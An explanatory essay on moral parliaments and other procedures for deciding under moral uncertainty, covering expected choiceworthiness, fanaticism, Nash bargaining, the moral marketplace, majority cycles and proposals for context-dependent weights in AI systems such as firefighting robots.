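# Moral parliaments with context-dependent weights in AI decision-making

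## What is a moral parliament, and what does a delegate's weight stand for?

A moral parliament is a procedure for deciding what to do when someone is unsure which moral theory is right. The decider imagines an assembly of delegates who represent rival moral views, gives each view seats in proportion to its weight, and then does what the assembly would decide. Philosophers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute devised the procedure for a single person who is unsure. AI researchers have since adopted it and related procedures for machines that act on behalf of many people who disagree. In most of this work, the weights stay fixed from one decision to the next. A newer proposal lets them change with the situation, so a view might hold sixty seats in one decision and fifteen in another.

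Moral parliaments are meant to address moral uncertainty. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) illustrates the problem with Alice, who can spend £20 on a pleasant restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Even if Alice knows every relevant fact about nets and malaria, she may not know whether she has to give the money away, because she does not know how strong her duties to distant strangers are. Catholic theologians argued over a version of this problem in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Jansenists held that one must avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it.

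A moral view, or moral theory, ranks or scores the available actions. Utilitarianism is one example, and a list of absolute prohibitions is another. A credence is a number between 0 and 1 that measures confidence in a view. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons a view gives for choosing an action. Some views only rank actions from better to worse, while others assign numbers that also show how much better one action is than another. This difference causes many of the problems discussed below.

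### Kira's dinner

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence among four moral views. Human Welfare is a utilitarian view that counts only human well-being. Vertebrate Welfare also counts pigs but treats the welfare of clams as negligible, and Animal Welfare counts pigs and clams alike. No Pork is a deontological (rule-based) view that eating pork is always wrong.

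| View | Kira's credence | Dishes it permits | Dishes it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40% | pie | linguine, curry |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 30% | linguine | pie, curry |
| Animal Welfare | 10% | curry | pie, linguine |
| No Pork | 20% | linguine, curry | pie |

The simplest rule, "my favourite theory", is to do what the view with the highest credence permits. Under this rule, Kira orders the pork pie although she is 60% confident that doing so is wrong. Another defect is that the rule's output depends on how one counts theories. Suppose someone has 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism, and then notices that utilitarianism comes in ten equally plausible varieties. Each variety now has 9%, so egoism is the favourite, and she must act as an egoist even when all ten varieties forbid it. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defended the rule in 2014 but gave it up in 2022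 because it can lead an agent to make a series of choices that is worse in expectation, according to every view she takes seriously, than another series open to her.

A similar rule, "my favourite option", avoids the counting problem. For each dish, Kira adds up her credence in the theories that permit it, which gives 40% for the pie, 50% for the linguine (30 plus 20) and 30% for the curry (10 plus 20). She orders the linguine. But this rule treats every verdict of "impermissible" as equally serious, even though the wrong dish only slightly reduces her pleasure according to Human Welfare and involves the slaughter of creatures that matter morally according to Animal Welfare. The rule also implies that one should take a 49% risk of committing an atrocity rather than a 51% risk of doing something slightly wrong, which few people would accept.

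Maximising expected choiceworthiness, or MEC, takes the size of the stakes into account. It copies the standard treatment of empirical risk. For each action *a*, multiply each view's score for *a* by the credence *c* in that view and add up the results:

EC(*a*) = Σ *c*(*t*) × *t*(*a*), summed over all views *t*.

The action with the highest total wins. Newberry and Ord assign no scores to Kira's dishes and only judge it plausible that MEC would favour the curry. To see what that judgement requires for the two dishes without pork, let Kira's extra enjoyment of linguine over curry count as one unit. Human Welfare and Vertebrate Welfare each put the linguine one unit ahead. No Pork permits both dishes and ranks them level. Animal Welfare puts the curry ahead by *N* units, which is the harm to the clams minus Kira's lost pleasure. The linguine's expected lead is then 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.1*N*, so the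 curry wins if *N* exceeds 7. A view to which Kira gives a tenth of her credence can therefore determine which dish is chosen, provided that the harm to clams is large enough on that view.

### Two troubles with adding up scores

That calculation was easier than most because the three utilitarian views all count Kira's enjoyment, which gives them a shared unit, and No Pork dropped out because it ranked the two dishes equally. If the pork pie is an option again, there is no longer a shared unit. Nothing in utilitarianism or the prohibition determines how many units of dining pleasure equal one violation of an absolute prohibition. Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparison, and some, including Brian Hedden, think it is insoluble. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) illustrates the danger with one theory scored in "utils" and another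 in "micro-utils". The theory with the smaller unit gets larger numbers and therefore too much influence over the decision, though nothing morally relevant has changed.

One repair is to look for common ground between theories, as with Kira's enjoyment, but utilitarian and Kantian views seldom have enough in common. Another is to posit a universal scale of choiceworthiness for every theory's verdicts, but it is unclear how anyone could know where on the scale a given theory's verdicts fall. A third is to rescale the theories' scores statistically, for instance by giving each theory's scores the same variance. Newberry and Ord point out that such rescaling can conflict with principles of rational choice such as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The spread of a theory's scores depends on which options are on the list, so adding a dish that nobody orders can reverse the ranking of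 the other dishes.

Even if someone found the right scale, MEC would still face the problem of fanaticism, in which a view with tiny credence and enormous stakes determines the decision. Newberry and Ord's example is a theory on which killing any animal, even an insect and even by accident, is as bad as killing a human being. Hardly anyone believes this theory, but someone who gives it a tiny credence and follows MEC may end up planning her life around not killing insects.

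*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a small firefighting robot that has time to attend to only one of two rooms. The right-hand room holds a collapsed person. The left-hand room is home to four people, with a 50% chance that they have already escaped. Utilitarianism scores going left at −1 and going right at −2, since going left saves two people in expectation. Deontology scores left at −10,000 and right at −1,000, reflecting a strict duty to rescue someone in obvious and immediate danger. If utilitarianism has a weight of 0.99 and deontology 0.01, the expected score is −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right even though utilitarianism favors left and holds 99% of the weight. With these scores, deontology would prevail at any weight above about one in nine thousand.

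Szabo and colleagues also prove that the problem in the example is general. For any set of views, any set of actions and any credence, however small, one can add views with no more than that credence whose scores are large enough to determine the MEC ranking on their own. They offer alternatives that trim extreme scores or take a weighted median, but acknowledge that these have drawbacks too. Under the weighted median, a view with more than half the weight decides everything, no matter how much is at stake on the others. A rule that ignores stakes in this way would let Kira eat the clams on the basis of half her credence.

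### The proposal of 2009

The parliament was an attempt to avoid both of these failures. Nick Bostrom had suggested the idea in 2006 and worked on it with Toby Ord. He first published it on New Year's Day 2009 in a short blog post, *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009), which presented it as "a kind of metaphor" that was somewhat under-determined but seemed to get things roughly right.

To use a moral parliament, a decision-maker lists mutually exclusive moral theories and assigns each a probability. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and then vote, believing that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. The decision-maker acts on the result. In Bostrom's example, a person has 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. Her parliament would mostly vote for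 her own satisfaction, but the utilitarian delegates could concede nearly everything else in return for the few things they care about most. She might live selfishly and donate part of her income to research on existential risks.

This arrangement reduces both problems with MEC. No one has to convert one theory's scores into another's, because each delegate uses only her own theory to decide what to trade and for what. A theory also gets no extra seats for having enormous stakes. Its delegates can concentrate their influence on the issue that alarms them, but their total influence is limited.

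In Kira's case, a parliament of a hundred would seat 40, 30, 10 and 20 delegates. Newberry and Ord expect it to settle on lentil curry, since no delegate would strongly object to the curry and sixty would strongly object to the pie. This is an informed guess about a negotiation, because the case isn't described in enough detail to derive the outcome. MEC also selects the curry, but there the clams matter through the size of *N*, whereas in the parliament they matter because ten delegates have votes to trade.

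The weights therefore matter more in a parliament than under MEC. In MEC's weighted sum, a view with a low weight can still sway the decision if its scores are large. A view's influence in a parliament comes almost entirely from its seats, so it is harder to postpone the question of how the number of seats is set.

### Confidence or headcount

In the philosophical literature, a weight is a degree of belief. Kira's 40% weight on Human Welfare means she is 40% confident that it is the correct view.

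Papers on AI mostly use the same numbers to represent a theory's support within a group. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026), which gives context-dependent weights their first formal treatment, uses a credence to mean the proportion of people in a group who endorse a theory. If half the population prefers to judge actions by rules and half by consequences, each approach gets 0.5. A footnote mentions one person's relative confidence as another possible reading. Szabo and colleagues likewise define credence as the extent to which a society advocates a theory. Ecoffet and Lehman, who trained software agents on small simulated trolley problems, use both meanings. They define credence as the degree of belief of the agent or its designer, but the designer may set it by surveying stakeholders, and their voting method treats it as a fraction of "an imagined electorate".

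A weight of 0.6 has the same effect on the calculation wherever it came from, but its source matters a good deal for what people can use it to justify.

Credence and population share differ first in what should change them. If Kira hears a good argument that clams can suffer and matter morally, her credence in Animal Welfare should rise immediately, but the share of the population that holds Animal Welfare rises only when other people change their minds. Conversely, if ten thousand egoists move to town, the population share of egoism rises without anyone having learnt anything about ethics.

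The two measures can also give different weights for the same group at the same moment. Suppose a hundred people are each 60% confident in utilitarianism and 40% confident in some deontological view. Averaging their confidence gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4. But if a survey asks each person to name the one theory they endorse, all hundred may answer "utilitarianism", which leaves deontology with no seats and discards the uncertainty that the parliament was invented to respect.

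If a delegate's weight is Kira's confidence in a view, a decision that ignores the view risks being terrible by her own standards; if the weight is a headcount, the decision gives someone reason to complain of unfair treatment. Szabo and colleagues object to fanaticism chiefly on this second, democratic ground, since people are unlikely to accept a machine that may entirely ignore the views most of them hold. The headcount reading also avoids an objection to the whole philosophical project. Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Hedden deny that a person's beliefs about basic moral principles affect what she ought to do. Harman argues that if they did, ignorance of those principles would excuse wrongdoing, and she thinks it does not. Whether or not that argument works against Kira, it does not apply to a parliament that represents citizens, because their claim to seats rests on fairness among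 people and not on the chance that they are right. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) similarly denies that the central challenge for AI in general is to identify "true" moral principles.

Allocating seats by headcount also has a drawback. A vicious doctrine with 30% support gets 30% of the seats, even if a person who weighs theories by plausibility could give it little or no weight.

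### Fixed and context-dependent weights

A fixed weight is the same in every decision. A context-dependent weight is a view's starting weight, or base weight, adjusted for the situation or the action being judged.

Szabo and Modgil give the example of Sally, who is planning a holiday with a software assistant that has proposed Malaga and Lanzarote. She asks for the carbon footprint of each trip and leans towards Malaga because of it, which is an argument from consequences. The assistant reminds her that on earlier trips she held to a principle of choosing places with better-value hotels, which favours Lanzarote. Sally replies that sustainability matters more this time, because the weather will be gorgeous and she will hardly be in the hotel. If her past choices implied a weight of 0.6 for the hotel principle and 0.4 for the carbon argument, an assistant with fixed weights would use those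 figures for every trip, including this one. One with context-dependent weights might change them to 0.3 and 0.7 for a sunny week outdoors, and return to the old figures for a rainy weekend in a city.

In Sally's example, the adjusted weight is closer to a measure of how far a view's verdict can be relied on in the case at hand. Neither reading of a weight fits it, because Sally has not become less confident that value for money is a sound principle, and no population has changed its mind. Szabo and Modgil still call the adjusted weight a moral credence, but only the base weight is a credence in either of the senses above.

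Sally's change of mind could also be described as a change in scores rather than weights. Perhaps her principles count for as much as ever, but a bad-value hotel is a smaller evil when she will only sleep there. Under MEC the two descriptions lead to the same choice, as long as the new weights apply to all the options alike, because only the product of weight and score counts. In a parliament they have different effects. If the hotel principle loses half its seats, its delegates have less power over everything on the agenda. If it keeps its seats but has less at stake on this trip, its delegates give up little by conceding Malaga and can ask for something in return. Anyone who wants to change the weights therefore needs a reason to give the view less say, beyond the fact that it has less at stake.

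The distinction may never come up for a person deciding for herself. Sally can revise her judgement in mid-conversation, and she answers to no one for it. But when a machine acts for many people, somebody has to collect its weights in advance. Szabo and Modgil envisage researchers putting simulated dilemmas to large numbers of people, as in the Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars. The researchers would infer from the answers what each person values and combine the results into a single standard for the machine. These generic dilemmas leave out most of the circumstances in which the machine will later act. Someone who says that consequences should decide is usually picturing a case in which the consequences are known. The machine may have to act in a burning building, with only seconds to decide and too little computing power to predict the consequences. Szabo and Modgil argue that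 the consequentialist view should then count for less than the survey suggests.

That may well be right, but the respondents did not say it. They answered questions about one kind of case, and an engineer's adjustment rule determines how much their answers count in another kind.

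## How do the delegates reach a decision?

Bostrom did not work out which bargains the delegates would strike, and the same allocation of seats can lead to different decisions under different rules. Philosophers have since described three procedures in some detail. In proportional chances voting, a view's weight sets its delegates' chance of getting their way. In weighted Nash bargaining, the weight is an exponent in the formula used to choose the outcome. In the "moral marketplace", the weight sets the view's share of the decision-maker's money or other resources.

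### A lottery that never takes place

Newberry and Ord recommend proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. Before voting on a motion, the delegates negotiate. They may trade votes, add new options to the list or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote.

Under plurality voting, a view with 51 of 100 seats could ignore the other 49. Under a lottery, those 49 votes have a 49% chance of producing an outcome the majority may detest, so the majority has a reason to offer a compromise. Even a bloc of ten gives it some reason to do so. Newberry and Ord distinguish their rule from "random dictator", in which a voter drawn by lot gets her first choice. The odds are the same, but their delegates negotiate before voting, so the winning vote may well be for a compromise.

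A real lottery would sometimes select an option that almost nobody supports. To avoid this, Bostrom proposed that the delegates believe a lottery will decide, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. Newberry and Ord keep this device. Members of a real parliament would discover the actual rule after a few sessions, but Newberry and Ord reply that the delegates are imaginary, so one can stipulate that they never find out. That is a fair answer for a thought experiment, but it is unconvincing if the delegates are capable AI systems that might work out the rule.

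The trick can also let a widely disliked option win when similar options split the vote. Suppose 84 of the hundred delegates think option X is dreadful. They belong to six views with 14 delegates each, and each view has its own favourite among six other options, though all 84 consider those six nearly equally good. The remaining 16 delegates want X, and no offer will change their votes. The 84 expect a lottery that won't really happen, in which X would have a 16% chance however they divided their votes, so they see no reason to combine. Each view votes for its own favourite, and X wins with 16 votes to 14 for each of the others.

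*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a LessWrong forum thread that tried to formalise Bostrom's proposal, suggested several repairs. The parliament could vote on only two options at a time. It could use approval voting, in which a delegate may vote for as many options as she likes. Or it could eliminate one option per round, with delegates who forget the earlier rounds. Approval voting looks simplest, because the 84 would then have every reason to approve all six options they like. Voting on pairs can produce majority cycles, discussed at the end of this section.

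In another case from the thread, the delegates have nothing to trade because their parliament will only ever face one decision. Option A is vastly worse than option B according to one view, but a tiny bit better according to a slightly more probable view. The delegates who oppose A have no other issue on which to offer concessions, so A wins. Some contributors also worried that a delegate could threaten to vote down something everyone needs unless the others gave in to her demands. Bostrom wanted to exclude blackmail by stipulation but had not fully specified what that would cover. One contributor proposed replacing the clever delegates with a fixed algorithm merely inspired by parliaments.

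### Weight as an exponent

Bargaining theory offers such an algorithm. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat moral views as the parties to a negotiation and apply a solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. The calculation starts from a disagreement point *d*, which is what happens if the delegates fail to agree. A view's gain from an option *x* is its score for *x* minus its score for *d*. Leave out any option that some view ranks below *d*. For each remaining option, raise every view's gain to the power of that view's weight *p* and multiply the results:

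N(*x*) = Π (*u*ᵢ(*x*) − *u*ᵢ(*d*))^*p*ᵢ, multiplied over all views *i*.

The delegates choose the option with the largest product. Lotteries between options also count as options, and a lottery's score under each view is its expected value.

The views do not need a common scale, because multiplying all of one view's scores by ten multiplies every option's product by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. The result also does not depend on whether identical views are counted separately or together. Two identical views with weights of 0.2 have the same effect as one view with a weight of 0.4, because the exponents add up.

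An example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt shows how the decision depends on the weights. Option A is worth 1 to View 1 and 0 to View 2, and Option C is the reverse. Option B is a compromise worth 0.7 to both. The disagreement point is worth 0 to both, and *p* is the weight of View 1.

Suppose the delegates have provisionally settled on B and consider adding a chance *t* of A. View 1's expected score rises to 0.7 + 0.3*t*, and View 2's falls to 0.7 − 0.7*t*. It is easier to maximise the logarithm of the Nash product, which is

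*p* ln(0.7 + 0.3*t*) + (1 − *p*) ln(0.7 − 0.7*t*).

The slope of this expression at *t* = 0 is 3*p*/7 − (1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* exceeds 0.7. For any lower *p*, even a slight chance of A reduces the product. By symmetry, so does a slight chance of C unless *p* is below 0.3. The delegates therefore choose B with certainty for every *p* from 0.3 to 0.7. Above 0.7, setting the slope to zero gives *t* = (*p* − 0.7)/0.3, so the chance of A rises linearly with *p* and reaches 100% only when View 1 has all the weight.

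MEC can also handle this case if the two views' scores are on the same scale. It gives A a total of *p*, B a total of 0.7 and C a total of 1 − *p*. It too selects B when *p* is between 0.3 and 0.7, but it switches straight to C below that range and straight to A above it.

| Weight of View 1 | MEC's choice | View 2's score under MEC | Chance of A under Nash | View 2's expected score under Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
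| 0.69 | B | 0.70 | 0% | 0.70 |
| 0.71 | A | 0 | 3% | 0.68 |
| 0.85 | A | 0 | 50% | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | A | 0 | 83% | 0.12 |

Weights estimated from a survey, or from a person's own sense of confidence, will be slightly wrong. Between 0.3 and 0.7, a small error makes no difference under either rule. Near 0.7, it can matter a lot under MEC. If the right weight is 0.69 and the estimate is 0.71, View 2 loses everything under MEC, whereas Nash bargaining exposes it to a 3% chance of A.

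That protection depends on drawing lots. A decision-maker who instead takes the likelier option will switch from B to A as *p* passes 0.85, so the jump still happens, but at a different point. If lotteries are unavailable from the outset, B wins whenever View 1's weight is below 1, because View 2 gains nothing from A and A's product is therefore zero. This removes the jump, but it has the unwelcome effect that a view with a hundredth of the weight could block A.

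Like MEC, Nash bargaining maximises a weighted sum, but it sums the logarithms of the gains, so a further gain counts for less when a view has already gained a lot. It therefore favours options that are fairly good on every view. Newberry and Ord regard the search for compromise as a strength of parliaments and complain that MEC tends to select extremes. For instance, if B were worth only 0.45 to each view, MEC would never select it, because either A or C always has a total of at least 0.5.

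If lotteries are available, though, Nash bargaining would not select that B either, because tossing a coin between A and C gives each view an expected score of 0.5, which the formula ranks above the compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this counts against the approach. In their example, James is dividing a charitable budget between poverty relief and animal welfare. If each cause does the same good per pound however much it gets, the formula ranks two plans equally: splitting the money in proportion to James's credences, and giving it all to one cause picked at random with those credences as the odds. But people who want to split a donation usually prefer splitting it to gambling it all on one cause.

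When there are only two options and the views disagree about them, the formula often recommends only a lottery. Suppose each view's fallback is as bad for it as the option it likes less. The product is then proportional to λ^*p* × (1 − λ)^(1 − *p*), where λ is the chance of choosing View 1's favourite, and it is largest when λ equals *p*. The stakes for each view make no difference. Greaves's lecture slides, *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, give the case of someone who is 90% confident that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, and 10% confident that it is seriously wrong. Under MEC, she would probably abstain. Under Nash bargaining, she would eat meat with a probability of 90%.

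Greaves also points out that the formula fails if any view is completely indifferent between the options. That view's gain is always zero, so every product is zero and the formula can't rank the options. One could leave such a view out of the decision, but a view on which the options differ only minutely would still have full influence on the bargain, because only the proportions between its gains matter.

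In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged the bargaining approach inferior to at least one version of MEC. In the journal version (2024), they called it an open question which approach is better.

### If the delegates cannot agree

In a wage dispute, the disagreement point, which is what happens if the parties fail to agree, might be a strike. A party that would suffer badly from a strike has to accept worse terms. Moral views do not literally negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree, and someone has to choose a disagreement point. That choice can affect the outcome as much as the weights do.

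One candidate is each view's worst case, the lowest score it gives to any available option. The three-option example used this point. Its drawback is that an option nobody wants can change the decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker, Abdullah, torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans.

| Proposal | All-species score | Humans-only score |
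|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine experiments on rats | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah gives the two views equal weight. Without the rat proposal, the worst cases are 10 for the all-species view and 0 for the other, and disease eradication wins with gains of 5 and 9. Adding the rat proposal lowers the all-species view's worst case to −50. The gains from disease eradication become 65 and 9, which multiply to 585, while those from cash transfers become 60 and 10, which multiply to 600. Someone else's proposal to inject rats has therefore changed Abdullah's choice to cash transfers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this by ignoring dominated options when they set the disagreement point. An option is dominated if another is better on some view and worse on none.

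Doing nothing is another candidate for what happens if the delegates can't agree, and perhaps the most natural one for a machine that can always decline to act. But inaction may be the best outcome according to one view, in which case its delegates lose nothing by refusing every proposal, however little weight they have. In other cases, inaction is so bad according to the dominant view that its delegates have almost no bargaining power. For example, suppose there are two ways to repair a failing dam. A view with 99% of the weight scores outcomes by lives saved, which are 1,001 with the first repair, 1,000 with the second and none if nobody acts. A view with 1% scores these outcomes at 0, 1 and −1. Nash bargaining selects the second repair, so one more person dies than with the first. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition for such results and conclude that the approach resists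 fanaticism better than MEC but isn't immune to it.

A random dictator can also supply the disagreement point. If talks fail, each view's favourite option goes ahead with a probability equal to the view's weight. Views with two joint favourites need an extra rule. A heavier view has a better fallback, so its weight affects the result even without an exponent. Contributors to the LessWrong thread debated whether to add an exponent as well. One suggestion was to use equal exponents when the fallback already reflects the weights, and unequal exponents when the fallback is neutral. In the three-option example, the range in which the delegates choose B for certain narrows from 0.3–0.7 to 0.42–0.58 when the weight is moved from the exponent to the fallback.

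### The moral marketplace

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) model the delegates as traders in a market. Each delegate owns a share of the decision-maker's resources equal to her view's weight and may spend it as she likes. Delegates make a deal only if each expects to do better than by acting alone. If they make no deal, each spends her own share, so the money is divided in proportion to credence. This outcome is the disagreement point, and Nash's formula uses it to determine which deal they reach. The formula gives every delegate an equal exponent, so a view's weight affects the deal only through the disagreement point.

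Kaczmarek and colleagues' Procreation case shows why delegates might want a deal. Jane plans to give away her savings and is equally torn between total utilitarianism, on which it is good to create more happy people, and anti-natalism, on which it is wrong to create anyone. She can fund fertility treatment, contraception or malaria nets. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the fractions of her savings that go to each, the result scores 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m* for the utilitarian and −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m* for the anti-natalist.

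If each delegate spends her half on her own cause, the two donations cancel out and the result scores zero on both views. Multiplying the two scores gives 9*m*² − 100(*f* − *c*)², which is largest when all the money goes to nets. Each delegate would rather fund her own cause, but both prefer nets to donations that cancel out.

That result depends on the weights being close to equal. With the same scores, the delegates give everything to nets only when the utilitarian's share is between about 45% and 55%. At 70%, the utilitarian could get a score of 4 by acting alone, more than the 3 she would get from nets, so the delegates settle on roughly a third for fertility treatment and two-thirds for nets.

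A decision-maker often can't divide what is at stake. In such cases, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each delegate a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the weight of her view. The winner chooses the action, but the delegates can agree beforehand on what the winner will do.

In Mining Safari, ten giraffes are trapped in shaft A and twenty canaries in shaft B, and water is rising. Blocking one shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns the others. Blocking neither saves some of each. Partly blocking both kills them all. The decision-maker is equally torn between Peter Singer's view that a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's and Shelly Kagan's view that it counts a quarter as much.

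| Action | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 10 |
| Block B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Without a deal, Singer's delegate would block B if she won and Kagan's would block A. The expected scores are 15 for Singer's view and 7.5 for Kagan's. Agreeing to block neither gives them 16 and 8, so both accept. On these figures MEC would block B, because its average score is 12.5, against 12 for blocking neither. But the figures contain a slip. Kaczmarek and colleagues say that six giraffes and twelve canaries survive if nobody blocks a shaft, which makes the scores for blocking neither 18 and 9. With those scores, the marketplace and MEC no longer differ, since both recommend blocking neither.

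In the case called Trolley, a runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless the decision-maker pushes a man called George into its path. She has 10% credence in a view that tells her to push him and 90% in one that forbids it. The delegates have nothing to negotiate, because one wants to maximise the chance of a push and the other wants to minimise it. If a lottery weighted by credence decides, George has a 10% chance of being killed. Newberry and Ord had already objected to letting a random draw settle what is permissible. Among Kaczmarek and colleagues, one finds the lottery plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

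They therefore offer a second version, in which the delegates still bargain as if a lottery will decide, but the decision-maker then takes whichever action is most likely to win. She does not push George. This is close to Bostrom's trick and has the same drawback as in the three-option example. Small changes in weight have gradual effects during the bargaining but can still change the final choice abruptly.

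Equal exponents also make the result depend on how views are counted. Suppose View 1 in the three-option example holds 70% of the tickets. The bargain gives A a 29% chance. If View 1 is split into two identical views with 35% each, the formula multiplies three gains instead of two, and View 1's gain appears twice. A's chance rises to 38%, although nobody's moral beliefs have changed. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe the choice between equal and unequal exponents as unimportant for their purposes, but it matters to anyone who builds such a system, because they have to decide what counts as one view.

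### Majority cycles

Splitting every decision into votes on pairs of options would prevent similar options from dividing a majority, but it can produce a cycle in which every option loses to another. Suppose three views hold a third of the seats each. One ranks A above B above C, another ranks B above C above A, and the third ranks C above A above B. Two-thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The delegates cannot resolve the cycle by trading, because each vote covers only two options and no other business.

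Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect. A parliament that takes narrow decisions one at a time can make a series of choices that is worse, on every view, than another series it could have made. Considering more decisions together reduces the problem, because delegates can bargain across them. The problem disappears only if the parliament settles every choice of a lifetime in one meeting, which is impossible in practice. Newberry and Ord suggest using common sense about how much to put on the agenda. They also think cycles are almost unavoidable for any approach that avoids fanaticism. They cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who showed for empirical uncertainty that any approach must be reckless about tiny probabilities of enormous stakes, be excessively timid, or allow preferences that run in circles.

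Adjusting the weights does not help much, because with these three rankings the cycle persists as long as each view has less than half the seats, and a view with more than half wins every vote. The second version of the marketplace has the same problem. The lottery tickets give A a two-thirds chance against B, B a two-thirds chance against C, and C a two-thirds chance against A, so a decision-maker who always picks the likelier option ends up in the same cycle.

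MEC avoids cycles because it gives each option a single total. If A's total is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's must be higher than C's. This assumes that A's total is the same whether A is compared with B or with C. If the weights or scores change with the pair of options being compared, MEC can produce cycles too.

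## What could justify giving a moral view more weight in one situation than in another?

The main reason to keep a moral theory's weight fixed is that the theory is meant to apply in every situation. Kant's test is whether one could will one's maxim as a universal law (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, 2016). Utilitarianism likewise makes no exception for emergencies. Someone who is 60% confident in utilitarianism is 60% confident in a theory that already covers burning buildings, so being in one gives her no reason to change her confidence.

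Only evidence about the theory's truth should change her confidence. Almost all work on decisions under moral uncertainty assumes that degrees of moral confidence behave like probabilities, as *Moral Bayesianism* points out. If they do, Bayes' rule determines how learning a fact *E* should change the credence *c* in a theory *t*:

*c*(*t*, given *E*) = *c*(*t*) × P(*E*, given *t*) / P(*E*).

A fire is no more likely if utilitarianism is true than if it is false, so learning of a fire should not change one's credence in utilitarianism. In *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, Podgorski describes moral uncertainty as "quarantined" from most descriptive facts in this sense. Learning that a policy would raise GDP might make him more confident that the policy was right, but it would not change his credence in utilitarianism.

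Facts about a situation can sometimes be evidence for a moral theory. Podgorski imagines a wise friend, Ulrikke, who spends her Saturdays volunteering for whatever cause she thinks worthiest. Someone who trusts her judgement can use a moral theory to predict where she will be, and can also use where she is as evidence about which theory is true. Suppose someone gives equal credence to a theory that puts poverty relief first and a theory that puts a workers' revolution first, and thinks Ulrikke gets such questions right 80% of the time. If they find her at a homeless shelter rather than with the local communists, their credence in the poverty-relief theory should rise from 0.5 to 0.8. That credence should still be 0.8 on Monday, whereas a context-dependent weight returns to its base value when the situation is over, so evidence of this kind can't explain the change in weight.

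Defenders of context-dependent weights therefore need a different kind of reason. They might argue that a view's verdicts are unreliable in some situations, that people are more confident in a view on some issues than on others, that different decisions affect different people, or that people's own judgements vary with context.

### Verdicts reached in a hurry

A moral theory can be true in every situation and still be hard to apply in some. Consequentialists distinguish a standard, which explains what makes actions right, from a guide, which people can follow from day to day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to investing. "Buy low and sell high" defines success but is little help to someone choosing shares, for whom "diversify" is better advice. A machine has only an estimate of what utilitarianism requires, which a particular program produced in the time available.

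Szabo and Modgil's argument depends on this gap. A machine aggregates estimates of each theory's verdict, and in some circumstances its estimates for one theory are much less accurate than its estimates for another. Less accurate estimates deserve less influence, so a theory should count for less in circumstances that make the estimates of its verdict less accurate, even if most people endorse the theory.

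The main example is FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. It can deal with only one of two rooms. The right-hand room holds an unconscious patient who will die without help. The left-hand room holds a large stock of insulin, and many diabetics may die without it if the blockade continues. FROBO's deontological view has one rule, to fight fires where someone is in immediate danger, which favours the right-hand room whether or not the blockade lasts. Its utilitarian calculation favours the left-hand room because FROBO predicts that the blockade will last. A more thorough analysis would have shown that the blockade was likely to end fairly soon, but FROBO had neither the time nor the computing power for it.

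Szabo and Modgil call this factor resource bounds. They assume that a machine can apply rules efficiently but can't do the same for calculating consequences, because there are too many combinations of actions to evaluate and because predicting effects takes a lot of computation when the facts are uncertain or other agents are present. They acknowledge that the claim about rules is contested. They also list uncertainty, novelty and supererogation as factors, without claiming that the list is complete.

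The uncertainty at issue here is mainly about an action's wider, downstream consequences. Doubt about the present facts, or about whether an action will have its intended effect, may trouble a deontologist just as much as a utilitarian. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone steers it towards one. The five might be escaped murderers and the one a scientist on the verge of a medical discovery, but the five might equally be scientists and the one a murderer. If the person deciding knows nothing about any of them, these possibilities cancel out, and saving five still has the higher expected value. Her ignorance makes it more likely that she will regret her choice, but it gives her no reason to expect the opposite choice to turn out better.

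A novel situation can be a reason to give rules less weight. If a park bans vehicles to protect pedestrians and an ambulance needs to enter to collect an injured person, the driver should break the rule, because whoever wrote it did not foresee this case. A rule utilitarian, who values rules because following them generally promotes well-being, can say that the rule is unreliable here because following it would reduce well-being. This explanation is less convincing for a deontologist, who does not treat the rule as an estimate of anything else. Szabo and Modgil's deontological example is a rescue robot that follows Isaac Asimov's law against letting humans come to harm so literally that it interferes with an emergency tracheostomy. But the rule in that example is badly stated, and the remedy is to write a better one.

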